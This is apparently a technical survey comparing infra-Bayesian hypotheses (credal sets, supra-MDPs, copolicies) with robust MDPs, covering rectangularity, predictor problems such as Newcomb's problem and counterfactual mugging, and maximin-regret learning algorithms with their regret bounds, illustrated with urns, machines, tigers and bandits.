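Consistency also affects how the agent learns. After an observation, each hypothesis's weight changes in proportion to the difference between its value if every outcome still possible pays 1 and its value if they all pay 0. For a single distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. For a set, it also depends on the rewards for outcomes the observation ruled out. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn with exactly one third of each colour, then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The weight of Ellsberg's urn falls to 1/3 if yellow pays nothing,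 but rises to 3/5 if yellow pays 1. The weights therefore reflect both how well each hypothesis predicted the observation and how much the agent still has at stake under it.

### Predictors and a first implementation

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses objects more general than credal sets for problems in which something predicts the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

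Kosoy lets the hypothesis include both predictions but treats a false prediction as if it led to an unlimited reward, so the worst case never involves one. Taking one box guarantees $1 million and taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one. This does not work for every such problem. For example, if both boxes are transparent, the prediction may be about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and if the predictor leaves the box empty, that prediction is never tested.

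Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corners of its set of affine measures, which is enough because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners. For the urn, it would need only the pairs for $y=0$ and $y=2/3$. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in a test with unknown odds, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so it cannot yet plan in anything like an MDP.

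## How uncertainty sets and credal sets correspond

The infra-Bayesian version of an MDP, the supra-MDP, is almost the same as a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular uncertainty set. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also describe links between states, hidden information and predictions of the agent's policy. Some of these hypotheses correspond to the harder kinds of robust MDP, and others have no robust MDP counterpart.

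### Supra-MDPs and copolicies

A supra-MDP has states, actions, rewards, a starting state and a discount factor. Instead of a transition kernel, it has a rule $T$ that gives a credal set $T(s,a)$ of distributions over next states for each state and action. ("Supra" refers to the supremum, because the term comes from a setting where the agent minimises losses and the worst case is therefore a maximum.) A robust MDP with $\mathcal P_{sa}=T(s,a)$ has the same components, provided that each $\mathcal P_{sa}$ is closed and convex. In the tiger problem, for example, $T$ contains every distribution with an extinction risk from 0.08 to 0.2 for unprotected tigers, and a single distribution elsewhere.

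The two models differ in what the adversary may do. In a standard robust MDP it picks one kernel. In a supra-MDP it follows a copolicy, a rule $\sigma$ that gives the distribution of the next state for every history $h$ and action $a$, subject to

$$\sigma(h,a)\in T(s_h,a),$$

where $s_h$ is the state at the end of $h$. Under one copolicy, unprotected tigers face a risk of 0.08 in the first year and 0.2 in every later year. Under another, the risk depends on how many years the conservation group has neglected them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call the same object a "selection", and their credal sets cover the next reward as well as the next state.

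If the agent observes the state, every copolicy is an environment in the sense of the last section. Together, the copolicies generate a crisp causal law $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda(\pi)$ contains the distributions over histories that can result from policy $\pi$. An ordinary MDP has only one copolicy, its kernel.

This is the adversary that Grand-Clément allows to change the kernel over time. For closed sa-rectangular sets, changing the kernel does not affect the best guarantee, so the robust MDP and the supra-MDP have the same value. They also share a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. Determinism matters here because crisp causal laws cover only deterministic policies.

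As in robust value iteration, the agent can work backwards from the last step. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, let $V_0(s)=0$ and

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{p\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big].$$

The maximising actions form an optimal policy, which depends on the state and the number of steps left. The immediate reward $r(s,a)$ has to be inside the maximum. If the conservation group compared only the values of the next state, it would ignore the cost of protection and pay for it in every year but the last. With the reward included, the group pays only if at least five years remain.

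The recursion works because a copolicy specifies the adversary's choice separately for every history, so its choice after one history never restricts its choice after another. The worst case over the whole future therefore splits into a worst case for the next step and worst cases for what follows.

### Links between actions and between states

An uncertainty set that is not sa-rectangular also generates a crisp causal law, since each kernel in it is an environment. But in general, no supra-MDP on the same states generates that law. In the example of the two oils, the law contains only mixtures of the two real machines, so running hard guarantees 7.87. A supra-MDP with the states "working" and "broken" must also include the machine that breaks often and is slow to repair, which lowers the best guarantee to 7.5.

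The loss is larger at the junction from the section on fixed and changing kernels, with $p$ fixed at 0 or 1. Under the law generated by the two kernels, the agent is guaranteed 4.29 if it can toss a coin on the first visit. A supra-MDP would have to allow both outcomes for both actions, which lowers the guarantee to 0.

The coin matters even more for s-rectangular sets if the kernel can change at every step. An adversary that knows a deterministic policy also knows the next action, so it loses nothing by moving first. So for deterministic policies, an s-rectangular set and the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it generate the same law. At the junction, a planner can guarantee only 0 under that law, whereas a robust planner who can randomise can guarantee 2.37. To match the higher value, the infra-Bayesian hypothesis must include a coin and specify that the adversary chooses $p$ before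 the coin lands.

Hidden states can express such commitments. In a supra-POMDP, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, and a credal set describes the starting state. In the oil example, the state includes which oil is in the machine and whether the machine works, but the agent observes only whether it works. The adversary chooses the initial probability of each oil, and all later transitions are ordinary. Breakdowns and repairs stay linked because the oil is part of the state and never changes.

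Every crisp causal law can be represented by a supra-POMDP. Let each state be a pair $(\mu,h)$ of an environment and a history. At the start, the adversary picks a distribution over the environments compatible with the law, which are those with $\mu^\pi\in\Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. The environment $\mu$ then stays fixed. When the agent takes action $a$, the next observation has distribution $\mu(\cdot\mid h,a)$, and the action and observation are added to $h$. The agent sees only the latest observation. Converting this supra-POMDP back into a law gives the original law. The construction usually has infinitely many states, so it doesn't give a practical way to compute a policy.

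Sometimes the agent can work out the state from the history, and then the backward recursion applies again. For example, if a machine's risk of breaking depends on how often the operator has run it hard since the last breakdown, the operator can keep count and treat the count as part of the state.

### Mixing environments and mixing kernels

Both theories use convex sets, but the sets contain different kinds of mixture. A credal set over histories contains mixtures of whole environments, as if a single coin toss before the first step chose between them. A convex uncertainty set contains mixtures of transition probabilities, as if there were a new toss at every step.

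Suppose the agent takes action 1 on its first two visits to the junction. Both visits have the same outcome if $p=0$ or $p=1$, and therefore under every mixture of these two environments. With $p=\tfrac12$, the outcomes differ half the time. The kernel with $p=\tfrac12$ is therefore not in the law that the other two generate, which is why adding it lowers the best guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37.

In a supra-MDP, the two kinds of mixing don't conflict. Suppose a coin decides at the start whether the adversary follows copolicy $\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_2$, and let $w(h)$ be the probability that it is following $\sigma_1$, given the history $h$. The next state then has the distribution

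$$w(h)\,\sigma_1(h,a)+\big(1-w(h)\big)\,\sigma_2(h,a),$$

which lies in $T(s_h,a)$ because that set is convex. The mixture is therefore a copolicy too.

This argument needs an adversary whose choices can depend on the history. If a fair coin flip sets the annual extinction risk of unprotected tigers at either 0.08 or 0.2, the risk in the first year is 0.14. Survival is evidence for the lower value, so the risk falls to 0.136 after one year and 0.104 after ten. A copolicy can reproduce this decline, but a fixed kernel can't because it gives the same risk every year.

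### Rectangularity as a condition on beliefs

Economists arrived at rectangularity through the problem of updating. In the urn example from the last section, conditioning each distribution separately made the agent reverse its plan. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) points out that an agent that updates this way may prefer $f$ to $g$ today but prefer $g$ to $f$ after learning whether some event occurred, regardless of the answer. An agent that never reverses its preferences this way is dynamically consistent.

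Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, found out which sets of distributions avoid the problem. Suppose the agent will learn whether an event $L$ has occurred. A set $C$ is rectangular if, for any $\mu$, $p$ and $p'$ in $C$, it also contains

$$\mu(L)\,p(\cdot\mid L)+\mu(L^c)\,p'(\cdot\mid L^c),$$

where $L^c$ means that $L$ has not occurred. The probability of $L$, the beliefs after $L$ and the beliefs after $L^c$ can thus come from three different members of the set. With more steps, the same condition applies after every history.

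Equivalently, one can specify a set of permitted distributions for the next observation after each history, and let $C$ contain every distribution whose one-step conditionals always lie in these sets. For a fixed policy, a supra-MDP does this with $T(s,a)$ as the one-step set, so $\Lambda(\pi)$ is rectangular. Epstein and Schneider's one-step sets may depend on the whole history, whereas those of a supra-MDP depend only on the current state and action.

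Epstein and Schneider prove that if an agent's preferences after every history satisfy a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, the agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. The theorem assumes that every possible observation has positive probability.

To see why rectangularity is enough, suppose the agent receives $f$ if $L$ occurs and $g$ otherwise. Because the three parts can vary independently, the worst case is

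$$\min_{\mu\in C}\Big[\mu(L)\min_{p\in C}\mathbb E_p[f\mid L]+\mu(L^c)\min_{p'\in C}\mathbb E_{p'}[g\mid L^c]\Big].$$

This increases with the worst case of $f$ given $L$, whatever $g$ is, so the best choice after conditioning is also the best choice in the plan. The infra-Bayesian update can assign different values from ordinary conditioning, but within a single supra-MDP both rank the remaining choices the same way, so the agent doesn't need the infra-Bayesian update.

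*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes dynamic consistency, which concerns the agent's whole ranking of options, from time consistency, which concerns only its best decision. A planner needs only time consistency. Rectangular sets ensure both properties when every observation is possible, but in general neither property implies the other.

The infra-Bayesian update becomes necessary again when the agent has a prior over several supra-MDPs. Suppose it gives equal weight to two. In the first, a signal appears with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, and a bet on $X$ after the signal wins 1. In the second, the signal appears with probability 1/2, and a bet on $Y$ wins 1. Without a signal, the agent receives $g$. If $g=0$, planning to bet on $X$ is worth 0 and planning to bet on $Y$ is worth 1/4. If $g=1$, these values are 3/4 and 1/2. The better bet therefore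 depends on $g$, which conditioning on the signal discards.

### What a rectangular set leaves out

Every set of distributions has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, called its rectangular hull. Planning with the hull makes the agent consistent, but it can change the agent's preferences. Epstein and Schneider show this with a version of Ellsberg's urn in which the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2 and the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. As before, the agent prefers black-or-yellow, which guarantees 2/3, to red-or-yellow, which now guarantees 1/2.

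The hull also contains combinations that no such urn could produce, including one in which the probability of red is 5/9. This lowers the guarantee for black-or-yellow to 4/9, while red-or-yellow still guarantees 1/2, so the preference reverses. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic here, but they defend the hull in other cases. They argue that it need not be a list of what the agent considers possible, because it also reflects the agent's reasoning backwards from the end. Infra-Bayesians keep the original set and use their own update instead.

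A rectangular set can also prevent learning. In another of their examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability of going up can be anything in a fixed range, say 0.4 to 0.6. Even if the number has gone up in 600 of the first 1,000 steps, the range for the next step is still 0.4 to 0.6. Epstein and Schneider allow the range to depend on the history, but the modeller then has to specify how it narrows.

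Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. The original urn set is already rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is red. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) considers the same issue in statistics, where the data depend on an unknown parameter. If every parameter value allows all possible data, then by a result of Ellis, no set with more than one prior can be rectangular both for learning the parameter first and for learning the data first. The rectangular hull for learning the data first allows the beliefs after different data to come from different priors.

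This explains the trouble with the oils. A set of priors over the two oils, combined with the known behaviour of each, would be rectangular if the operator first learned which oil was in use. But the operator sees the breakdowns and repairs first, so the set is not rectangular, and its hull includes an impossible combination of both oils' worst effects. Representing an oil that stays the same requires a model with a hidden state and an agent whose update works without rectangularity.

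### Merging the states of a large MDP

Appel and Kosoy argue that an exact Markov description of the real world would need astronomically many states. A supra-MDP lets the agent merge states and still get a valid guarantee.

Let $c$ be a function that assigns every detailed state $s$ to a merged state $c(s)$. For a detailed state $s$ and action $a$, let $P_c(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be the distribution of the next merged state. The transition rule of the supra-MDP is

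$$\tilde T(\tilde s,a)=\text{closed convex hull of }\{P_c(\cdot\mid s,a):\ c(s)=\tilde s\}.$$

If the detailed states in a group have different rewards, the agent can use the lowest one.

Suppose a machine is new, worn or broken, and the agent merges "new" and "worn" into "working". When the operator runs it hard, a new machine breaks with probability 0.1 and becomes worn with probability 0.2, while a worn machine breaks with probability 0.3. A broken machine is as good as new after one step. In the merged model, a working machine that is run hard breaks with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. With the same rewards and discount factor as in the first section, always running the machine hard guarantees 7.87. In the detailed model, the same policy earns 8.70, starting from a new machine.

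The guarantee carries over because the detailed MDP behaves like one of the copolicies. After any history of merged states, the agent could in principle calculate the probability of each detailed state. The next merged state then follows the average of the distributions $P_c(\cdot\mid s,a)$, weighted by these probabilities, and this average lies in $\tilde T(\tilde s,a)$. So a policy earns at least as much in the detailed MDP as in the worst case of the merged one.

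The merged process is usually not Markov. The machine's risk of breaking is 0.10 just after a repair, 0.14 after one step and 0.17 after two, because the machine is increasingly likely to be worn. No single kernel on the merged states describes this, which is another reason to let the adversary use the history.

Merging also lets the agent leave difficult parts of the world unmodelled. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well, but can describe people's behaviour only by a set of distributions. A copolicy also allows for people reacting to what the robot did earlier. However, merging states that behave very differently makes the credal sets large and the guarantee weak. If the agent merged all three conditions of the machine, the lowest reward, and therefore the guarantee, would be 0.

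### When the outcome depends on a prediction of the policy

Suppose we describe Newcomb's problem as a robust MDP in which the first transition determines whether the closed box is full. The adversary knows the agent's policy, but nothing forces it to fill the box even if the agent would take only that box. The robust planner therefore takes both boxes, which guarantees $1,000, whereas taking only the closed box guarantees nothing.

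One could instead pretend that taking one box causes the money to appear. This gives the intended answer in Newcomb's problem but fails in counterfactual mugging, where the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The outcome on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, but no history that contains tails includes that action. Neither a kernel nor an environment can express this dependence, because both respond only to actions the agent has taken.

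The infra-Bayesian treatment of false predictions from the last section also works here, with the maximum reward of 1 replacing an unlimited reward. The adversary chooses the predicted policy at the start, as a hidden part of the state. If an action contradicts this policy, that branch of the process ends and its probability counts as reward. The remaining probabilities then add up to less than 1, so the model uses affine measures whose constant is the missing probability.

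For the mugging, we can rescale the money so that losing $100 counts as 0, breaking even as about 0.01, and winning $10,000 as 1.

| Agent's policy on heads | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Refuse | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the agent pays after the adversary predicted a refusal, the heads branch counts as 1 and the tails branch as 0.01, for an average of 0.505. Under either policy, the correct prediction is the worst one for the agent, so the adversary predicts correctly and the agent does best by paying.

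The formal condition for this method, pseudocausality, requires that there be an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that any other policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with $\pi^*$ is also optimal. This condition fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the prediction is not tested if the box is empty.

A small amount of noise fixes this. Suppose the agent plays many rounds, and the predictor fills the closed box in 1% of the rounds in which it expects the agent to take both boxes. If the agent then takes only that box, it contradicts the prediction. If the adversary makes the same false prediction in every round, the probability that no contradiction has occurred falls to 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. With enough rounds, taking one box becomes optimal.

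The following table matches the robust models to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. "Coin" stands for any source of random numbers that the adversary cannot predict.

| Robust model | Infra-Bayesian hypothesis | Is the best guarantee the same? |
|---|---|---|
| One known kernel | One environment | Yes |
| Closed convex sa-rectangular set, kernel fixed or changing | Supra-MDP on the same states | Yes |
| Convex s-rectangular set | Supra-POMDP that hides the adversary's choice | Yes, if the agent has a coin |
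| Fixed kernel from a list or a set that links states | Law generated by the kernels, or a supra-POMDP that hides the kernel | Yes, if the agent has a coin |
| None | Supra-POMDP that hides a predicted policy | No robust value to compare |

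## Learning when each hypothesis is a set of environments

A robust planner knows its uncertainty set and has to choose one policy for it. An infra-Bayesian learner has several hypotheses, each a set of environments, and doesn't know which ones are true. Unlike robust learners that train in a simulator, it collects its data while the adversary is already making choices.

### Maximin regret

Suppose the learner plays $K$ episodes. For every policy $\pi$, a hypothesis $M$ gives a credal set $M(\pi)$ of distributions over what can happen in an episode. If $R$ is the total reward of the episode, the best worst-case value under $M$ is

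$$V_M=\max_\pi\min_{p\in M(\pi)}\mathbb E_p[R].$$

The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution lies in $M(\pi)$ in every episode, whatever happened before. The adversary can choose a different member of the set each time, and can react to the past. The learner's maximin regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_K(M)=K\,V_M-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K R_k\Big],$$

where $R_k$ is its reward in episode $k$. Appel and Kosoy require a bound on this number for every hypothesis and every environment that satisfies it. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner that meets the requirement earns nearly as much as the best of them guarantees, or more.

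The junction from the section on fixed and changing kernels, with one visit per episode, illustrates how the choice of hypotheses matters. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$, and the good state is worth 1. If the learner has two hypotheses, that $p$ is always 0 and that $p$ is always 1, each has a value of 1. The learner finds out which is true on the first visit, so its regret is at most 1.

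Now suppose there is only one hypothesis, under which the adversary can pick either value of $p$ in every episode after seeing the action. This hypothesis has a value of 0, so no learner can have positive regret. A learner that always takes action 1 meets the standard even if $p$ is 0 in every episode and the learner gets no reward.

The learner can use data to resolve uncertainty between hypotheses, but it always has to guard against the uncertainty within a hypothesis. It can also consider all three hypotheses at once. Low regret on each of them requires it to earn almost $K$ if $p$ never changes, but requires no particular reward if $p$ changes.

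An infra-Bayesian agent that gives each hypothesis $M_i$ a prior weight $\zeta_i$ and maximises the weighted sum of worst-case values satisfies the same bounds up to a factor of $1/\zeta_i$. Suppose some learner has regret of at most $B$ on every hypothesis. The agent's weighted sum is at least as high as this learner's, so the weighted average of the agent's worst-case regrets is also at most $B$. None of these regrets is negative, because the adversary can always prevent the agent from getting more than $V_{M_i}$. The agent's regret on $M_i$ is therefore at most $B/\zeta_i$, or $100B$ for a hypothesis with weight 0.01.

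### How maximin regret relates to hindsight regret

Low hindsight regret implies low maximin regret. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that guarantees $V_M$, and let $V_k^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ against the adversary's choice in episode $k$. If $M$ is true, $\pi^*$ would have earned at least $V_M$ on average in every episode, so

$$\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^K V_k^\pi\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^K V_k^{\pi^*}\ \ge\ K\,V_M.$$

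Subtracting the learner's expected total from both ends shows that its maximin regret is at most its hindsight regret. Tian and colleagues use this inequality to introduce the minimax value as a weaker benchmark.

The argument holds for every true hypothesis at once, and the learner doesn't need any of them as input. In the running example with a known kernel, the hindsight regret of O-REPS is at most about 3,840 over 10,000 episodes. If some route guarantees a commuter 6 of the 10 available points each day, O-REPS earns at least 56,160 points on average over those episodes, even without being given that route or its guarantee.

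The converse is false, because a policy can have no maximin regret but large hindsight regret. In a test by Aryal and colleagues, the success probabilities of two arms can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. Always pulling arm 2 guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round, which is the best possible guarantee, so this policy's maximin regret is never positive. But if the probabilities stay at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, always pulling arm 1 would earn 0.3 more per round on average, so the policy's hindsight regret over $K$ rounds is $0.3K$.

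Maximin regret is also uninformative if a hypothesis allows every reward function, because $V_M$ is then 0 and every learner meets the standard. Adding narrower hypotheses doesn't always help. Suppose arm 1 pays 1 except in every tenth round, when it pays nothing, and arm 2 never pays. To be true, a hypothesis that applies the same credal sets in every round must allow arm 1 to pay nothing in all of them, so its value is 0. Hindsight regret, by contrast, compares the learner with arm 1, which earned $0.9K$.

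When the adversary controls the transitions, however, low maximin regret is still possible but hindsight regret can grow exponentially with episode length, as in the combination lock, so neither criterion can replace the other.

In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed a benchmark between the two, the empirical Nash value. It is the best worst-case value when the adversary is limited, in each state, to the choices it made there in some episode. If the adversary never changes its choices, regret against this benchmark equals hindsight regret. In the example with two arms, the benchmark would be 0.7 per round.

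A single unusual episode can lower this benchmark a lot. Suppose the adversary, choosing before it sees the action, sets $p=1$ at the junction in every episode but one, and $p=0$ in that one. The benchmark is then $1/2$ per episode, although always taking action 1 would have earned $K-1$ in total.

### An efficient algorithm and its limit

Tian and colleagues gave the first algorithm with sublinear maximin regret for games in which the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. Robust MDPs fit this description if the opponent chooses the transition probabilities.

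Their algorithm, V-OL, runs a separate bandit algorithm in every state. An action's payoff is its immediate reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value. These estimates are weighted averages of past payoffs, with a bonus that keeps them optimistic. The learner never estimates transition probabilities, which depend on actions it cannot see.

Since the opponent may change its behaviour, V-OL gives recent payoffs more weight. A parameter $G\ge1$ controls how much more. With $n$ states at each step, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the regret is at most

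$$\sqrt{G\,H^5nAK}+\frac{HK}{G}.$$

The first term grows with $G$ because the averages then rely on fewer observations, and the second shrinks because the averages adapt faster. The best choice of $G$ gives a bound of $H^2(nA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$. This bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, and each update takes little computation.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that a close variant of this method cannot do better than $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. To see the difficulty, suppose the learner visits the same state in each of a million episodes. The state causes no loss in the first 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average never rises above 0.01, so over the last 10,000 episodes the previous step receives estimates that total at most 100, while the true losses total 10,000.

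Restarting the average more often reduces this lag but discards data. If the average restarts after every $W$ visits, the loss from slow adaptation is about $W$ and the loss from repeated learning is about $K/\sqrt W$. The two losses are equal when $W=K^{2/3}$.

The February algorithm of Liu and colleagues checks for signs of change and restarts when it finds them. Its regret is of order $\sqrt K$ against an opponent that never changes its policy and $\sqrt{LK}$ against one that changes it $L$ times. The regret never exceeds order $K^{2/3}$, even when measured against their stronger benchmark.

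### Decisions from estimates

Appel and Kosoy obtained the $\sqrt K$ rate in 2025 with a different method, which treats each episode as a single round in which the learner picks a policy and observes the resulting path. The method extends work by Dylan Foster and coauthors on hypotheses that each contain one environment.

In each round the learner has an estimate $\bar M$ of what each policy will lead to. It looks for a mix of policies that does well against every hypothesis the data cannot soon refute. This requires a measure of how strongly the estimate conflicts with a hypothesis. For two credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use the one-sided distance

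$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \min_{\nu\in\Phi}\ D(\mu,\nu),$$

where $D(\mu,\nu)$ is the Hellinger distance, whose square is $1-\sum_x\sqrt{\mu(x)\nu(x)}$. The one-sided distance is zero whenever $\Psi$ is contained in $\Phi$. For example, if the estimate is that an arm pays with probability 0.5 and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is zero, because an adversary that satisfies the hypothesis could produce exactly such data. The distance in the other direction is positive, but it doesn't matter here.

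The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret can remain hidden. Let $\bar f(\pi)$ be the reward that the estimate predicts for policy $\pi$. The learner picks a distribution $q$ over policies, and the worst case is over nonnegative weights $w_M$ on the hypotheses that add up to at most 1:

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon=\min_q\max_w\Big\{\sum_M w_M\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\big[V_M-\bar f(\pi)\big]:\ \sum_M w_M\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\big[D^2(\bar M(\pi)\to M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

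"Fuzzy" refers to the weights. A hypothesis at a squared distance of $2\varepsilon^2$ from the estimate can still have weight $1/2$, so half its regret counts, whereas a strict cutoff would exclude it entirely.

Suppose a learner estimates that arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.6. Hypothesis $A$ guarantees at least 0.9 from arm 1 and does not constrain arm 2. Hypothesis $B$ guarantees at least 0.6 from arm 2 and does not constrain arm 1. If the learner only pulls arm 2, it gets no evidence about $A$, and it loses 0.3 per round when $A$ is true.

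If it pulls arm 1 with probability $x$, it gives up $0.1x$ per round according to the estimate. But the squared distance from 0.5 to 0.9 is about 0.106, so the constraint limits the weight on $A$ to $\varepsilon^2/(0.106x)$. With the remaining weight on $B$, the quantity to minimise is

$$0.1x+0.3\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{0.106x}.$$

For $\varepsilon^2=0.001$ the best $x$ is about 0.17 and the coefficient is about 0.034. More generally it is about $1.07\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

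Appel and Kosoy prove that, for any small failure probability $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_K(M)\le 2K\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2K\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/K},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ now takes its largest value over all possible estimates. The number $\beta$ bounds the total squared distance from the estimates to a true hypothesis, and $\alpha$ bounds the total amount by which the estimates overstate the learner's reward. If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the first term is of order $\sqrt{\beta K}$.

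The extra term $\alpha$ is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the estimate is 0.9. The estimate is at distance zero from the hypothesis but is 0.1 too high in every round.

They also prove a partial converse. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can have regret of order $K^c$ with $c<1$ on all the hypotheses. The upper and lower bounds don't match. For a coefficient of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and a good estimator, the upper bound is of order $K^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is of order $K^{1/2}$.

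### Estimates from a betting market

The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Every hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the market's odds are the learner's estimate. If the market's distribution for the next outcome is $m$ and the closest distribution that hypothesis $M$ allows is $\mu$, an outcome $o$ multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(o)}{m(o)}}+D^2(m\to M).$$

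This is a fair bet at the market's odds, because the square root averages $1-D^2$ under $m$. If the outcomes instead follow any distribution that $M$ allows, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth rises by at least $D^2$ on average.

The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis can't hold more than this total, so the odds can't stay far from that hypothesis for long. With $N$ hypotheses, this gives $\beta=\ln(2N/\delta)$. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the total squared distance is at most 12.2, however many rounds there are.

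Another bettor, the pessimist, always bets that the reward will be lower than the market predicts. It would profit steadily if the estimates stayed too high, which keeps $\alpha$ at order $\sqrt K$.

### From robust MDPs to halfspaces

The market has to be adapted for robust MDPs because their credal sets can have any shape, and no finite number of parameters describes them all. Appel and Kosoy replace each robust MDP with a simpler hypothesis. In each state and at each step, it keeps one recommended action and one linear inequality, and places no restrictions on other actions. The inequality requires, roughly, that the reward plus the value of the next state average at least the robust value of the current state. The distributions that satisfy it form a halfspace.

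The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, because it only drops restrictions. Following the recommended actions still guarantees the original robust value, which can be shown by working backwards from the last step. So a learner with low regret on the simpler hypothesis also has low regret on the original. For the tigers, the simplification would keep only the fact that protection gives them at least a 94% chance of surviving the year, and would drop the range of risks for unprotected tigers.

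For these halfspace hypotheses, $\beta$ is of order $Hn^2$, up to logarithms, and a modified version of the coefficient is of order $\sqrt{HnA}\,\varepsilon$. Together they give regret of order

$$K\sqrt{HnA}\sqrt{\frac{Hn^2}{K}}=H\sqrt{n^3AK}.$$

This result assumes rewards are scaled so that, under at least one permitted behaviour of the adversary, the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode is at most 1. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of 1 at every step, so comparing the two bounds requires multiplying the new one by $H$.

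The next table uses Tian and colleagues' scale. The numbers are for $H=10$, $n=10$ and $A=4$, without constants or logarithms. The learner can earn at most 10 per episode. The last row is Liu and colleagues' algorithm from November 2026.

| Algorithm | Regret | Per episode, $K=10^6$ | Per episode, $K=10^9$ | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-OL | $H^2(nA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | 3.4 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Decisions from estimates | $H^2\sqrt{n^3AK}$ | 6.3 | 0.20 | No |
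| Candidate value tables | $H^{5/2}n\sqrt{AK}$ | 6.3 | 0.20 | No |

In this example the $\sqrt K$ bounds only become better than the older one after 40 million episodes.

### Two benchmarks for the same game

The bounds of Appel and Kosoy and of Tian and colleagues use slightly different benchmarks. Appel and Kosoy's adversary sees the action before choosing the next distribution, whereas both sides move simultaneously in Tian and colleagues' game. At the junction, letting the adversary see the action first lowers the value from $1/2$ to 0. Liu and colleagues therefore point out that the 2025 result doesn't settle whether $\sqrt K$ is possible in the simultaneous game.

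Their own algorithm does settle it. It keeps a large collection of tables, each with a guess for the value of every state, and checks whether the guesses at successive steps are consistent with the losses it observes. It weights each table as a whole, but can combine the tables' recommended policies differently in each state. This addresses the lag in V-OL, where the estimates at different steps can drift apart. But with 100 states and 10,000 episodes, the proof allows for about $10^{500}$ tables.

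A simultaneous game can also represent an adversary that sees the action. The adversary's move is then a list with one response for each possible action. There are many such lists, but neither V-OL's bound nor the new one depends on their number. Both results therefore cover robust MDPs with sa-rectangular sets that have finitely many corners, provided the adversary fixes a Markov policy at the start of each episode. Appel and Kosoy also allow the adversary to react to earlier events within the episode.

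### Robust bandits and computing time

The simplest setting has no states. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm an unknown credal set over outcomes, and the adversary chooses from this set in each round. Kosoy proved regret bounds of order $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, for hypotheses that restrict the outcomes by linear equations. Appel and Kosoy later reduced the dependence on the dimension $Z$ of the hypothesis class from $Z^2$ to $Z$. Neither result bounds the computing time.

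Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case with a polynomial-time learner. An arm $x$ and an outcome $y$ are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. The average outcome has to satisfy

$$Cy+Bx+d=0,$$

where the learner doesn't know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$. For instance, a farmer might choose amounts of water and fertiliser, which determine the total expected harvest of two crops. The adversary decides how the total divides between the crops, which sell at different prices.

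The points $(1,x,y)$ that satisfy the equation lie in an unknown linear subspace, and the learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarises the directions it has seen so far. For each arm it computes the lowest value of the reward plus a penalty,

$$\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big],$$

where $p(x,y)$ is large if the outcome lies far outside the ellipsoid. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is surprising enough, then enlarges the ellipsoid. The learner never needs to find the whole subspace, because directions that the adversary doesn't use can't hurt it.

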